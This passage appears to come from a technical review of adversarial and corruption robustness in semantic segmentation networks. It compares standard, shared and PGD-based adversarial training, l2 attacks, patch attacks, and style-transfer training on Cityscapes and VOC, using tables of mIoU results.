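*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) compares two ways of adversarially fine-tuning a Cityscapes network. Standard adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each image, while shared adversarial training uses one for several images. Both networks performed about equally well on clean images. The standard version was more robust to perturbations made for individual images, and the shared version was more robust to both targeted and untargeted universal perturbations.

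The targeted attack reached the success threshold of 0.95 with a perturbation of size 62.5 against standard training and 111.7 against shared training. These sizes are apparently in colour levels out of 255, and both are many times the usual radius of 8. Against shared training, the perturbation visibly showed the target scene and dominated the original image.

Standard training therefore left the network easier to attack with a universal pattern than training designed to resist such patterns did. The pattern sizes are upper limits on robustness, and they apply to a demanding attack in which the adversary wanted the network to output one particular scene. The comparison predates the stronger segmentation attacks, and the later papers on PIR-AT and SegPGD-AT do not repeat it on their own networks.

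### A different limit on the perturbation

Gu and colleagues used the l-infinity limit in all their adversarial training, but they also tested their networks with BIM under an l2 limit, which lets a few colour values change a lot. The table gives the mIoU of PSPNet in percent.

| Training | VOC, l2 BIM | VOC, PGD 100 steps | Cityscapes, l2 BIM | Cityscapes, PGD 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 3.4 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
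| PGD, 3 steps | 51.6 | 13.9 | 32.2 | 4.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 47.2 | 17.0 | 27.9 | 22.8 |
| DDC-AT | 45.4 | 10.5 | 48.9 | 13.0 |

Training under either the l-infinity or the l2 limit seems to help considerably against attacks under the other. However, the l2 attack is weak. Even ordinary networks still score 12% to 15% under it, and DDC-AT scores almost 49% on Cityscapes, although stronger attacks reduce its score to zero. Croce and colleagues trained and tested PIR-AT only under the l-infinity limit.

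### Patches

A patch attack changes a small region of the image without any limit on colour. With $M$ equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x^{\text{adv}} = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot p, \qquad p \in [0,1]^{w \times h \times 3},$$

where $p$ contains the pattern. An adversary can print the pattern and stick it on a sign or a wall, whereas an ordinary perturbation requires control over the digital image. Song and colleagues cite such stickers as a danger to automated driving.

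A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 1.1% of a 473 by 473 image, but it can change colour values by up to 255 levels. Adversarial training with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 never exposes the network to changes of more than 8 levels. The patch may also cause wrong labels outside its area, because segmentation networks use surrounding context.

l-infinity training might help if it makes the features less sensitive in general, or it might leave this use of context untouched. The papers on DDC-AT, SegPGD-AT and PIR-AT do not test either possibility. A useful test would score only the pixels outside the patch, since the adversary has replaced what is inside it, and would include an ordinary network with the same architecture.

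### Noise, blur and weather

Noise and blur are not attacks, because nobody chooses them to raise the loss, but they can still far exceed the radius. The papers on these three training methods do not report how their networks perform on corrupted images. PIR-AT also uses random Gaussian blur as data augmentation, so a fair test would compare it with an ordinary network trained with the same blur.

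Most of the evidence on corruption comes from a different approach. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation Networks*, trained networks on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. They wanted the networks to rely less on texture and more on shape. Their method divides each photograph into random cells and gives each cell the style of a different painting. To do so, it adjusts the features $f(c)$ of the photograph to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the features $f(s)$ of the painting:

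$$z = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))} + \mu(f(s)).$$

A decoder then turns $z$ back into an image. The objects keep their outlines, so the original segmentation maps still apply. Restyling one image with 16 cells takes about 4 seconds. Developers only have to restyle the 2,975 Cityscapes training images once, which takes about 3.4 hours.

Hamscher and colleagues tested the networks on Cityscapes images with reduced contrast, noise, blur, high-pass filtering and scrambled frequency phases. Their robustness score is the average mIoU on these images divided by the clean mIoU. The last column shows that average in percent, calculated by multiplying the score by the clean mIoU. SegFormer is a transformer network.

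| Network | Training images | Clean mIoU | Robustness score | Average mIoU when corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Original | 74.4 | 27.1 | about 20 |
| | Restyled, 16 cells | 63.4 | 53.9 | about 34 |
| SegFormer | Original | 67.8 | 32.5 | about 22 |
| | Restyled, 4 cells | 58.1 | 57.8 | about 34 |

The score for DeepLabv3+ nearly doubles, but part of the rise comes from the lower clean mIoU in the denominator. The mIoU on corrupted images rises by about 70%. The losses on clean images are mostly in rarer classes, with motorcycle IoU dropping from 59.7% to 33.9% while road loses about one point. Restyling only half of the cells keeps clean mIoU at 71.1% but gives up some robustness. The tests do not include rain, snow or fog.

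### Does restyling also protect against attacks?

Hamscher and colleagues report that training on restyled images protects networks against attacks they were not trained on. It raised relative accuracy, which they define as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, by up to 58% for untargeted attacks and 61% for targeted ones.

But the only attack tested on the restyled networks was FGSM, which takes a single step. In Gu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes scored 43.8% mIoU under FGSM and 0.3% under 100 steps of PGD. Training with three-step PGD raised the FGSM score to 57.5%, but 100 steps of PGD still reduced that network to 4.0%. A network can therefore improve a lot under FGSM and still have almost no robustness. The restyled networks should be tested with at least a long PGD attack before they are compared with adversarially trained ones.

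The variety of the training images may explain the gain better than a greater reliance on shape, which is the explanation Hamscher and colleagues give. In their experiments, networks trained on images with the texture smoothed away relied most on shape but were the least robust to FGSM. With DeepLabv3+, restyling a quarter or half of the cells protected better than restyling all of them, even though it increased the reliance on shape less. Hamscher and colleagues did not combine restyling with adversarial training, though the combination might protect a network against both corruption and attack.
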